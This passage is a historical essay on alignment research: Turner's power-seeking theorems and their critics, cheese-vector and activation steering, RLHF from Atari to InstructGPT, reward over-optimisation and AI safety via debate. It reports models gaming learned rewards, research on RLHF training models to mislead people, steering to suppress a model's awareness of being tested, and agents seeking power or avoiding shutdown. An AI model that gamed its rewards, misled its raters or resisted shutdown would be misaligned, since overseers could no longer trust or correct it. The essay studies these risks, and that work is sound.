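Turner's second project grew out of the puzzle about random goals. Many safety researchers believed in instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, help with almost any final goal. In 2019 Turner thought he could prove a version of it. He formalised power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, the definition he uses in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

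The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state s is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward it receives for being in s already, and E averages over the reward functions it might have. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

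Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a hallway that leads to two rooms, where it must pick one and stay. The reward for each of these three endings is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off collects the same reward forever, so the formula gives the off state a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent in the hallway can pick the better room, so the hallway has a higher power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

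Turner and his co-authors proved a general version of this in 2021. If the possible futures from one state include a relabelled copy of the possible futures from another, the first state has at least as much power under most reward functions. Their second theorem covers two actions that lead to different regions, when no third action leads to either. If the first region's futures include a copy of the second's, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second. To define "most", they take any set of rewards, shuffle which state gets which, and count the arrangements that favour each option. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for the three endings, there are six arrangements. A very patient agent switches itself off in the two where "off" is worth 3, and heads for the hallway in the other four.

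The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally for its reward function. It does not model training, so it does not show which reward functions or policies training tends to produce. Turner and his co-authors also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

### Disputes over what the theorems show

At the end of his PhD, Turner wrote in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* that he had made "a lot of profound mistakes". Some were social, such as trying to catch up with other thinkers and letting himself be distracted from his main aim. He also wished he had left the power-seeking work sooner.

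A fellow researcher agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion, and had also moved on from them. But the researcher thought that understanding power-seeking was useful, and asked why Turner regretted working on it. Turner answered that the work was better than nothing, but asked how plausible it was that somebody would one day credit his theorems with solving the alignment problem. He admitted that this sort of reframing can make any research look small. The other researcher did find that outcome plausible, because people might build on the formal work to design systems without power-seeking incentives. More immediately, the paper helped persuade reinforcement-learning specialists at DeepMind that alignment is hard, because they took a paper from a major conference more seriously than informal essays.

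Turner's verdict soon became harsher. He says he recognised in July 2022 that he had spent thousands of hours proving theorems on the false assumption that the reward function is the agent's goal. In practice, a training algorithm uses reward to adjust a network's weights, and the resulting network need not have reward as its goal or even represent it. In October 2024 he wrote that he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis but sometimes fantasised about retracting the best-known paper, in case it misled people into using optimal policies to predict what training will produce.

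*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which discusses risks from large neural networks, cites the theorems as the formal statement of instrumental convergence, and other researchers have since proved further theorems using the same model. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorems are not enough to support the argument for catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he reconstructs that argument as requiring the claim that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue some aims so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. That claim is far stronger than the claim that power is useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he has other goals too.

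He objects that the theorems concern whether an agent would avoid being switched off, which matters mainly once somebody has shown that the agent is pursuing something catastrophic. He also objects that "power" in Turner's sense means only being well placed to reach one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

Thorstad next objects that the same counting argument would make the danger easy to fix. Suppose the designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep in various ways but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still two rooms, the best of the twelve endings is in Dreamland in five out of six arrangements, so the argument implies that most agents would choose to go there. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would see that the ten states are much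 the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it means giving up the idea that we can predict what an agent will prefer by counting states.

The last objection is the most damaging. An agent that values being off more than anything else will switch itself off, even if most rearrangements of its values would lead it to do something else. The number of such rearrangements matters only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad points out that he values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her, and that he was hardly lucky not to have the opposite preference.

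Turner and Thorstad, from different starting points, have found much the same gap between the theorems and trained networks. The theorems describe optimal behaviour for given rewards, and neither researcher thinks this settles what a trained network will do. A researcher who had never seen a language model could have noticed the gap, and Turner noticed it before he began his work on steering language models.

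In another part of his case, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and its answer ruled out giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a model that describes good conduct may still act differently. He also concludes, more cautiously, that assumptions about a system's architecture may play a major part in whether some power-seeking arguments succeed. If he is right, a theorem about agents in general can't replace knowledge of the particular kind of system.

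*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses Thorstad's earlier criticism but still defends a "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence, using a more general framework than Turner's. It argues that results about instrumental convergence are more likely to predict agents' behaviour when the agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. This claim is narrower than the original slogan because it makes the prediction depend on an agent's opportunities.

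### The cheese vector

In 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory as an alternative to thinking in terms of a single fixed goal. They proposed that training leaves a network with many influences on its decisions, or shards, each active in certain situations. A person's concern for a friend, for instance, may be stronger when the friend is in sight. At the end of the year Turner switched to experiments, because he was tired of arguing online and Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that he would convince more people by doing something they did not know how to do.

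His team began with a network that another group had trained for a study of goal misgeneralisation. The network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, controls a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes fetches it and sometimes heads for the corner.

According to *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's post about the work, the mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of mazes where the two routes diverged. Walking distance to the cheese would affect the choices of an agent that maximised reward, but this mouse's choices also depended on the straight-line distance, even after the team allowed for the length of the path. Turner had proposed checking for that effect before the project started, on the basis of shard theory. Using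 four measures of distance, the team correctly predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese in 83.3% of new mazes. One of the four had the opposite effect to what they expected, and they said they did not understand why.

This tested Turner's old theory in the kind of setting the theory described. The mouse was a reinforcement-learning agent in a small, fully visible world, yet the optimal policy for its reward poorly predicted what it did in mazes unlike those in training.

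To change the mouse's behaviour, Turner tried the first idea that came to him. He ran the network twice on the same maze, once with the cheese and once without, and recorded the activations about halfway through. Their difference is the cheese vector. With only two activations per layer, the arithmetic might be

(1, 3) with cheese − (0, 2) without cheese = (1, 1).

Each time the network chooses a move in that maze, the team subtracts (1, 1) from its activations at that layer and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Activations that would have been (4, 2) at a later square become (3, 1). The real vector has 32,768 entries because the layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid.

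At the starting square, subtracting the vector is trivial, because it turns the activations with cheese into exactly the activations without it. But the team used the same vector after the mouse had moved, when the subtraction no longer gives an exact match, and the mouse still mostly ignored the cheese and went towards the top-right corner. Across 100 mazes, the edit greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the fork.

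The team worried that any disturbance might have had this effect, so they added random numbers of similar size. These made the mouse move incoherently rather than ignore the cheese. Other results cast doubt on the idea that the team had found a motive. Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing, and a vector from one maze usually failed in another. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtracting the vector stopped the network from detecting cheese at one location. If so, the vector should work in any maze with the cheese in the same spot, and it did.

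The team then looked for the parts of the layer that mattered. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later reported eleven channels that track the cheese. Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching place in the maze, though this worked better near the top right than elsewhere.

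To check that these channels carried only the cheese's position, the team replaced the channels' values with values from other mazes. The probabilities of the mouse's moves changed by 0.88% on average when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and by 1.26% when it was not. For eleven other channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. The larger change in the cheese channels when the cheese's position differed fits the team's account, but Turner thought the difference was smaller than he would expect if that account were correct.

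One reader asked why the team called such a channel part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just record where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must consist of simpler parts like this one, and that changing the mouse's belief about the cheese's location counts as redirecting its motivation. That may be a reasonable use of "motivation", but it means the experiment can't show that the network has shards, because a designer who thought of the mouse as a map plus a route-finder would have expected the same result.

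### From the maze to GPT-2-XL

In January 2023, when Turner had seen the trick succeed on only a few mazes, he gave a 60% chance that this kind of edit could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% by 4 March, after some other vectors failed on the mouse, and raised it to 65% five days later, after seeing more results and learning of related work.

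By May his team had tried it on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They called the method activation addition. The input was now a prompt instead of a maze. The team ran the model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", recorded the residual stream just before the seventh attention layer each time, and subtracted one record from the other. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt.

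GPT-2-XL has 1,600 numbers at each position in the text, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose "Love" gives (3, 1) and "Hate" gives (1, 2). The difference is (2, −1), and a coefficient of 5 makes it (10, −5). If the new prompt would have given (4, 6) at that position, adding the vector changes it to (14, 1), and all the later layers work from these numbers. With the real Love-minus-Hate vector and the same coefficient, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" by declaring the other person wonderful.

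The team disclosed that most of its published examples were the best of three attempts. They also reported that in an hour of trying they could not find a vector that made the model speak French, and that a vector that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome stopped working after small changes of wording. For a more systematic test, they measured how well the model predicted various texts. A "wedding" vector improved its predictions of sentences about weddings and left its predictions of unrelated sentences about as good as before.

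In the maze, random vectors had wrecked the mouse's navigation, so the cheese vector was special because it left the mouse able to navigate. In the same check, GPT-2-XL wrote fluent text even with random vectors about as large as its own activations, so fluency didn't distinguish a good vector from a bad one. The team had to look for a specific change instead, such as more talk of weddings.

### Who steered language models first

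Turner later said he had foreseen the importance of this technique well before anyone used steering vectors on language models. The maze work led his team to the language-model work, since the same people applied the same subtraction to a language model within a few months. But Subramani and colleagues had already published steering vectors for a smaller GPT-2 in 2022, and had used arithmetic on them to change the sentiment of sentences. Both of the team's 2023 posts cite this paper.

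At the time, the team claimed only to be the first to steer a language model this way without using optimisation to find the vectors. Subramani and colleagues had trained theirs. Taking a simple difference is much faster, so a researcher can try many more ideas in a day. But researchers had used simple differences long before. By 2016, researchers working on image generators had computed a "smile vector" by subtracting the average code for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones. The maze post credits earlier work on a "truth vector" with inspiring the cheese vector.

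He also later misdescribed the forecast, calling the 60% his probability that the technique would be "a big deal" for language models. He had recorded it as the probability that the technique could quickly modify their values. Whether it would work well, deeply or reliably was, according to the post, a separate question. He deserves credit for writing down a number on so little evidence, but the number was close to even odds and moved by 30 points within a week.

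### How well steering has held up

Dozens of papers on steering followed in 2023 and 2024, and more recent ones have compared it with simpler alternatives. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested many ways of making two Gemma models produce text about a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt outperformed every other existing method, and finetuning (further training on examples) came second. Vectors made from differences of averages, close relatives of Turner's, did better at detecting whether a concept was present, where they were among the best methods.

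Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this. When they used labelled data to choose and name the autoencoder's features, steering with those features performed almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning, on the same benchmark. This narrows the gap, but prompting had beaten finetuning on that benchmark, so the result alone doesn't make steering the better choice for someone who can prompt the model.

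Reliability is a separate problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) trained vectors on many sets of questions, using 250 examples to train each vector and 500 more to test it. The vectors pushed the model the intended way on average, but on the six sets where steering worked worst, about half of the examples moved in the opposite direction. Rewording the prompts that produced the vectors did not fix this. A good average can therefore hide behaviours for which steering works no better than chance, and a handful of striking completions could not have revealed the problem.

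*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examined whether steering makes models acknowledge, in their written reasoning, a cue they had received about the answer. The size of the effect depended much more on the questions used for testing than on those used to make the vector. Some vectors had no effect on the questions they came from but still worked on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The cheese vector, by contrast, worked in the maze it came from but usually failed in others unless the cheese was in the same place. A researcher guided by the maze result would have tested the new vectors only on the questions they came from and discarded some that worked elsewhere.

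At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to steer Gemini towards higher benchmark scores and failed. But Anthropic's researchers used the same kind of subtraction to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that they were testing it. Telling a model that it isn't in a test would be an awkward substitute, because it may well make the model suspect one. Steering has lasted as a research tool that needs little compute and has some special uses. The maze post also raised the hope that one might subtract deception from a model as easily as cheese from a maze, but followed it with "Probably not," and the hope still lacks support.

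### The experiment and the theory behind it

Turner's hunch about an experiment transferred better than anything else he took from agents to language models. He thought of subtracting one run's activations from another's, tried it at once, and found that it worked on a convolutional network and then on a transformer. The method needs only activations that a researcher can record and change, and two inputs that differ mainly in the property she cares about. Every network discussed here has activations like this, and text makes it easy to write such pairs of inputs.

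Shard theory helped Turner choose the experiment, because a network with several goals that depend on the situation ought to be easy to push from one to another. It also predicted the effect of straight-line distance. But the steering results don't depend on the theory, and people had reached the same arithmetic without it. Turner still considers shard theory broadly correct, though he admits that it fits chatbots less naturally than agents, since it is harder to say what the shards of a model like Gemini would be than to find them in a maze-solver.

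Turner's record is nearly the reverse of the pattern that the accounts of how taste forms seemed to imply, in which choice of problem survives best and choice of experiment suffers immediately. This may be because of how he stated his problems. Olah asked how a network computes its output, a question that applies to any network. AUP needs Q-values and a harmless way of doing nothing, and the theorems need a reward function that the agent maximises. A language model trained to predict text has none of these, though Turner has suggested adding an output that estimates future reward so that AUP could run on it.

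His choice of problem survived, if the problem is stated broadly. From the penalty on side effects to the Love vector, he was asking what an AI system will pursue and how people can change that. He gave up a mathematical language for the problem, but he would probably have given up much of that language anyway, since his main objection to the theorems applies to the mouse as well as to GPT-2.

His success with experiments also calls for some caution, because Turner worked on impact measures, power-seeking and shard theory before he tried steering, and we hear most about the hunch that paid off. He had also changed how he worked by then. His team said they usually ran the fastest informative experiment first and left the literature review for later. The cheese vector was the first edit they tried, on the first network they examined, and a failure would have lost them very little time. The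 theorems took more than two years, and he could not have learned from the proofs that the assumption about reward was wrong.

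## Human feedback and debate, from simulated robots and digits to language models

Turner's theorems took an agent's reward function as given, but Paul Christiano started from the premise that for many tasks nobody can write one down. In 2015 he first wrote about having people judge an AI's behaviour instead. Two years later, he and his colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried the idea on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI then applied it to language models. Debate, a related proposal, was first tested on images of handwritten digits and has been harder to transfer to language models.

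### Learning a reward from comparisons

Suppose someone wants a robot to scramble an egg. She would have to define a good scramble in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough definition would often score well without making what she wanted. But she can recognise a good scramble when she sees it. So Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained one network to predict which behaviour a person would prefer, and trained the agent to maximise that prediction.

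Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward. In the second, the program shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and she picks the better clip, calls them equal or says she can't compare them. In the third, the reward predictor trains on all the comparisons so far.

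To learn from comparisons, the predictor needs a rule that turns rewards into choices. Christiano and colleagues used

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)),

where Σr̂₁ is the predicted reward added up over the first clip and Σr̂₂ is the same for the second. If the totals are 2 and 1, the person should choose the first clip about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the totals matters, as with the Elo ratings of two chess players. Training adjusts the predictor until its probabilities fit the choices people made. The team also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people slip even when one clip is plainly better. That lowers the 73% to about 71%.

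The method needed little feedback, taking between half an hour and five hours of human time in the robotics and Atari experiments. The agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 human comparisons per task. Results were more uneven on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it did better than an agent trained on the real score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to the cars it had to pass. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

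Christiano had considered using only computer-generated comparisons, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. The team used both. The program made no errors, always preferring the clip with the higher true score, so the researchers could measure how much human error hurt training. On the robotics tasks, human comparisons were typically only slightly less effective than the program's, and at worst about half as efficient.

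The researchers also removed episode endings that could give the agent hints. If an episode ends whenever the robot falls over, the agent can learn something about the task without any feedback, and the researchers could have mistaken this for learning from people. Their precaution depended on familiarity with reinforcement-learning environments.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up the same volley indefinitely. The agent had reached situations that the comparisons didn't cover. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training, and they carried this lesson over to their work on language models.

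### From clips to text

In his 2023 retrospective *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano describes how work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) moved to language. In mid-2017 his colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with LSTM language models, a type of recurrent network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, a schedule he now calls about 2.5 times too optimistic.

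Anyone who judged the idea by that prototype would have dropped it. The version that worked used GPT-2, a transformer, though its size and training data probably mattered as well as its architecture. Christiano stayed committed to the problem partly because he thought it was most important to study it in language. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that summer, was even more convinced of this and built a larger team in 2018.

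Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, expected most of the method to carry over, and it did. They kept the comparisons, the learned reward and the reinforcement learning, but asked labellers to choose among four texts instead of two, since a person who has already read the prompt may as well judge more continuations. Because the reward model had to understand language, they built it from the language model itself.

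The main addition was a penalty for drifting away from the original language model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here r is the learned reward for writing text y after prompt x, ρ is the probability that the original model would write it, and π is the probability that the model in training would. Suppose training has made a summary ten times as likely. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1, the team's setting for news articles, the penalty takes 0.23 off the reward. The average of this logarithm over what the model writes is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from the original.

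Experience with game agents would not have suggested the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because those agents began with random weights that were not worth preserving. But GPT-2 already wrote fluent English, and training could ruin it. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for cheerful text wrote strings of repeated words and exclamation marks. The team took the penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it on music and dialogue.

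With the penalty, style was easy to teach. After 5,000 comparisons, about as many as were used for one Atari game, labellers preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its vivid descriptions 86% of the time. Training on 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement.

A bug during this work reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model pursued whatever labellers liked least while still writing natural English. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They noted that such an error would usually have produced gibberish, and suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a run.

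### When labellers reward copying

The method worked less well for summaries, although the first results looked excellent. After the model was trained on 60,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues called this worrisome. They found that the model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers slightly preferred a program that just copied the first three sentences.

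Copied summaries tend to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, 26 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained in the usual way, on human-written examples. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The instruction about inaccuracy could not explain why labellers also preferred copied text to good human summaries, so the team suspected that some were checking mainly for copying, which is quick.

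Applying the lesson from Pong, that feedback should be collected continuously, made the problem worse. Three of the researchers had worked on the 2017 paper, and the team expected continuous feedback to be crucial. It did help with summaries, where labellers preferred the resulting model in roughly two-thirds of comparisons. But it made no difference for style, and it left little time to check the labels, which the researchers say is why they failed to detect and penalise the copying. Summaries were also harder to judge than Pong, where a labeller only had to watch a second or two of play. To choose among four summaries, a labeller had to read a good deal and weigh accuracy against coverage. The researchers agreed with each other on the best of four only about 60% of the time, and with the hired labellers about 40% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

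Their judgement of evidence held up better than their choice of procedure. They warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the labellers who trained it, because success shows only that the model has pleased them. This warning does not depend on architecture. It also led them to distrust a 96% preference that other researchers might have highlighted in the abstract.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, changed the procedure accordingly. They collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and told them regularly how they were doing. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. (With two summaries to choose from, chance gives 50%, so these figures aren't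 comparable with the earlier ones.)

Simple copying now did poorly on Reddit posts. But even the better-trained labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand. The labellers of 2019 had therefore been partly right, because the reference summaries for the news articles were a poor standard. Ziegler and colleagues had blamed careless labelling for a problem that was at least partly the dataset's fault.

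The new models were based on GPT-3. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from examples. The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, and labellers may have preferred them for their length. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about a third of the advantage of their larger feedback model over its example-trained counterpart. Even after a correction for length, people preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

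### From summaries to instructions

The researchers had used summaries as a convenient test, but they wanted models that would do whatever a user asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they gathered rankings of a model's answers across a wide range of tasks and used them to train InstructGPT. On the researchers' prompts, labellers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT was also more truthful and less often toxic, and did only slightly worse on standard language tests, though it still made simple mistakes.

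The smaller model's win is good evidence for the team's premise that a language model's size does not make it do what people want. It doesn't show that the smaller model had more knowledge, because GPT-3 was trained only to continue text and probably had many abilities that a user's plain request did not bring out.

It also leaves open whether people's approval tracks quality when answers become hard to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented at a major conference in 2025, argued that human feedback can train a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a review in ICLR Blogposts, concluded that major bugs might account for much of the evidence, since they made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When the reviewers fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found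 no support for the original claims. They did not dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The copying episode makes the original paper's conclusion easy to believe, and an expected result can survive on weak evidence, as the faulty diagram of attention heads did at Anthropic.

### Too much of a learned reward

A learned reward only approximates what people want. Past a certain point, training a model harder to maximise that reward makes it worse at what people want, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. Agents that exploit the score of a game show a related failure. Measuring over-optimisation directly would take a huge number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels,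 then trained language models against the second model and scored them with the gold one. The program that stood in for labellers on the robotics tasks in 2017 had served much the same purpose.

The gold score rises and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on such things as the size of the learned reward model. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the penalty.) Some calculus shows that the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Take α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are invented values. The gold score peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5, a divergence of about 20. It is back to zero when d is 12.2, a divergence of about 148, and from there the model is worse than before training.

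Gao and colleagues found that α and β change smoothly with the size of the learned reward model, so they could predict the gold score. Larger language models gained less from the training but peaked at about the same divergence. The gap between the two scores was also about as wide, so the larger models exploited the learned reward about as much as the smaller ones did.

The penalty that Ziegler and colleagues had introduced can keep a model from drifting too far. In these experiments, it raised the learned score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

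The Pong agent and these language models failed in the same way. Each trained against a reward model that was no longer being updated, and each moved away from the behaviour on which that reward model was reliable. Researchers therefore knew from the work with agents what to look for, but they had no measure of how far a model had moved, because the Pong failure showed up as strange behaviour on a screen. With language models, they could measure that distance as KL divergence from a good starting model and plot the failure against it.

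*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the standard, the same formula fitted well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. So over-optimisation doesn't depend on having a separate reward network. Correcting for length did not prevent it and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect, which leaves a researcher unsure how much improvement to expect from a given set. All these experiments treat a model's verdict as the truth, so they can't show what happens when the standard itself is wrong, as it is when human labellers reward copied sentences.

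### Debate, from pixels to stories

Everything so far depends on a person being able to recognise a good result. For tasks too complicated for that, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* to train two copies of an AI against each other. The copies take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information.

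Debate is meant to let a judge settle questions she could not settle alone. Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of an account with 1,024 entries, and the judge has time to check only one entry. She asks each debater for the totals of the two halves. Since they disagree about the whole, they must disagree about at least one half, so she repeats the process with that half. After ten rounds they disagree about a single entry, and she looks it up.

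Irving and colleagues made the point with an analogy to complexity theory. A judge with limited time who hears one side can check answers to problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters on both sides, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, which covers whatever a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

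Language models in 2018 could not hold such a debate, so the team used handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters competed to convince it. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four.

This was a neat way to test the structure of debate without language, and it worked. But a pixel is a fact about the image, and the judge was a neural network, without human prejudice or fatigue. So the experiment could not test whether people can follow an argument or spot a false one. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that this was an empirical question about humans.

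Debates between people gave less encouraging results. Beth Barnes and Christiano ran debates in 2020, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that they encountered obfuscated arguments, in which the debater on the wrong side could build a long, complicated chain of reasoning that the honest debater could not briefly rebut. The theory behind debate assumed that lies are easier to refute than the truth, but these debates showed that at least some lies are not.

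Later tests on reading comprehension gave conflicting results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) let judges see a short story for a limited time, and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used the same set of questions and found that it did. Its judges could not read the story at all, could question the debaters, and decided when a debate should end. All three changes could matter. If the first mattered most, debate helps when the debaters know much more than the judge, which is the situation its inventors had in mind.

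Six years after the experiment with digits, the 2024 study returned to the original plan and trained language models to win debates against copies of themselves, which made judges more accurate. In the discussion below his retrospective, Christiano says he had expected debate and similar methods to start working in an interesting way with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude". He had made a milder mistake of the same kind with the recurrent prototype and his 2018 deadline. Both times he misjudged how capable a model would have to be for the experiment to succeed, which he could not have learned from the work on Atari agents or digits.

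### Did success help safety or capabilities?

Christiano still stands behind the work. He says that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought it impractical to train an AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in the deeper difficulties. He wanted to remove the practical objection so that people would work on those difficulties. He never thought human feedback would be enough, because consequences are hard to evaluate and an AI might behave well only until it no longer had to.

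Critics within the safety community reply that the method made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver argued that human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment.

Christiano answers that the technique made only a modest difference. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on highly rated examples and the other with reinforcement learning on a learned reward, and in the comparisons he had seen, the second was only somewhat better. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, at a time when few people knew how good language models had become, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.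 He also says that somebody would soon have used human feedback anyway, and that holding back useful techniques would only make people underestimate AI for longer and then react more abruptly.

Oliver and Christiano came closer to agreement once they compared figures. Oliver put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion 2–5% of the total, and Christiano was probably happy to accept an effect of that size. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later, while Oliver's estimate was closer to 8–16 weeks. Oliver later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently not been trained with human feedback and behaved so badly that he considered it commercially hopeless. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without human feedback did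 not. Bing is therefore weak evidence for either side.

If others would soon have developed the method anyway, as Christiano argues in his defence, he deserves less blame for its effects on capabilities but also less credit for its benefits. He only partly acknowledges this, replying that developing it early allowed safety researchers to start sooner on the next problem. But he considers the best argument against the work's impact to be that most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3 and only began to work later, so researchers could have waited.

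Christiano thinks the more serious charge is that people who cared about safety helped to train large language models at all. He treats this as separate from human feedback, but the two were connected. In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei says that putting human feedback on top of language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since the smaller ones were not smart enough. Another co-founder adds that they also scaled models up to forecast AI progress. If Amodei remembers correctly, Christiano's estimate that his work sped up AI by only a few days may leave out the work's largest effect, giving his colleagues a reason to build bigger models.

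Neither this nor the spread of the method settles whether Christiano chose his problem well. Companies would have adopted human feedback to improve their products even if it had taught nobody anything about safety, and Christiano himself warns against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment. What happened to the problem when the systems changed is better evidence. Every Atari game keeps a score, which the researchers had to hide from the agent to make their point. A request for a good summary comes with no score, so the problem arose in language models without researchers having to stage it.

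Christiano set himself a harder test, which was whether solving the easy version would help people solve the version in which the judge can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Debate and other methods for that version reuse the learned reward and the expensive human judge, as he had predicted. But they needed far larger models than he expected, and the first human debates failed because of a kind of argument that had no counterpart in Pong or handwritten digits.

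## Reward hacking and wrong goals, from game agents to language models

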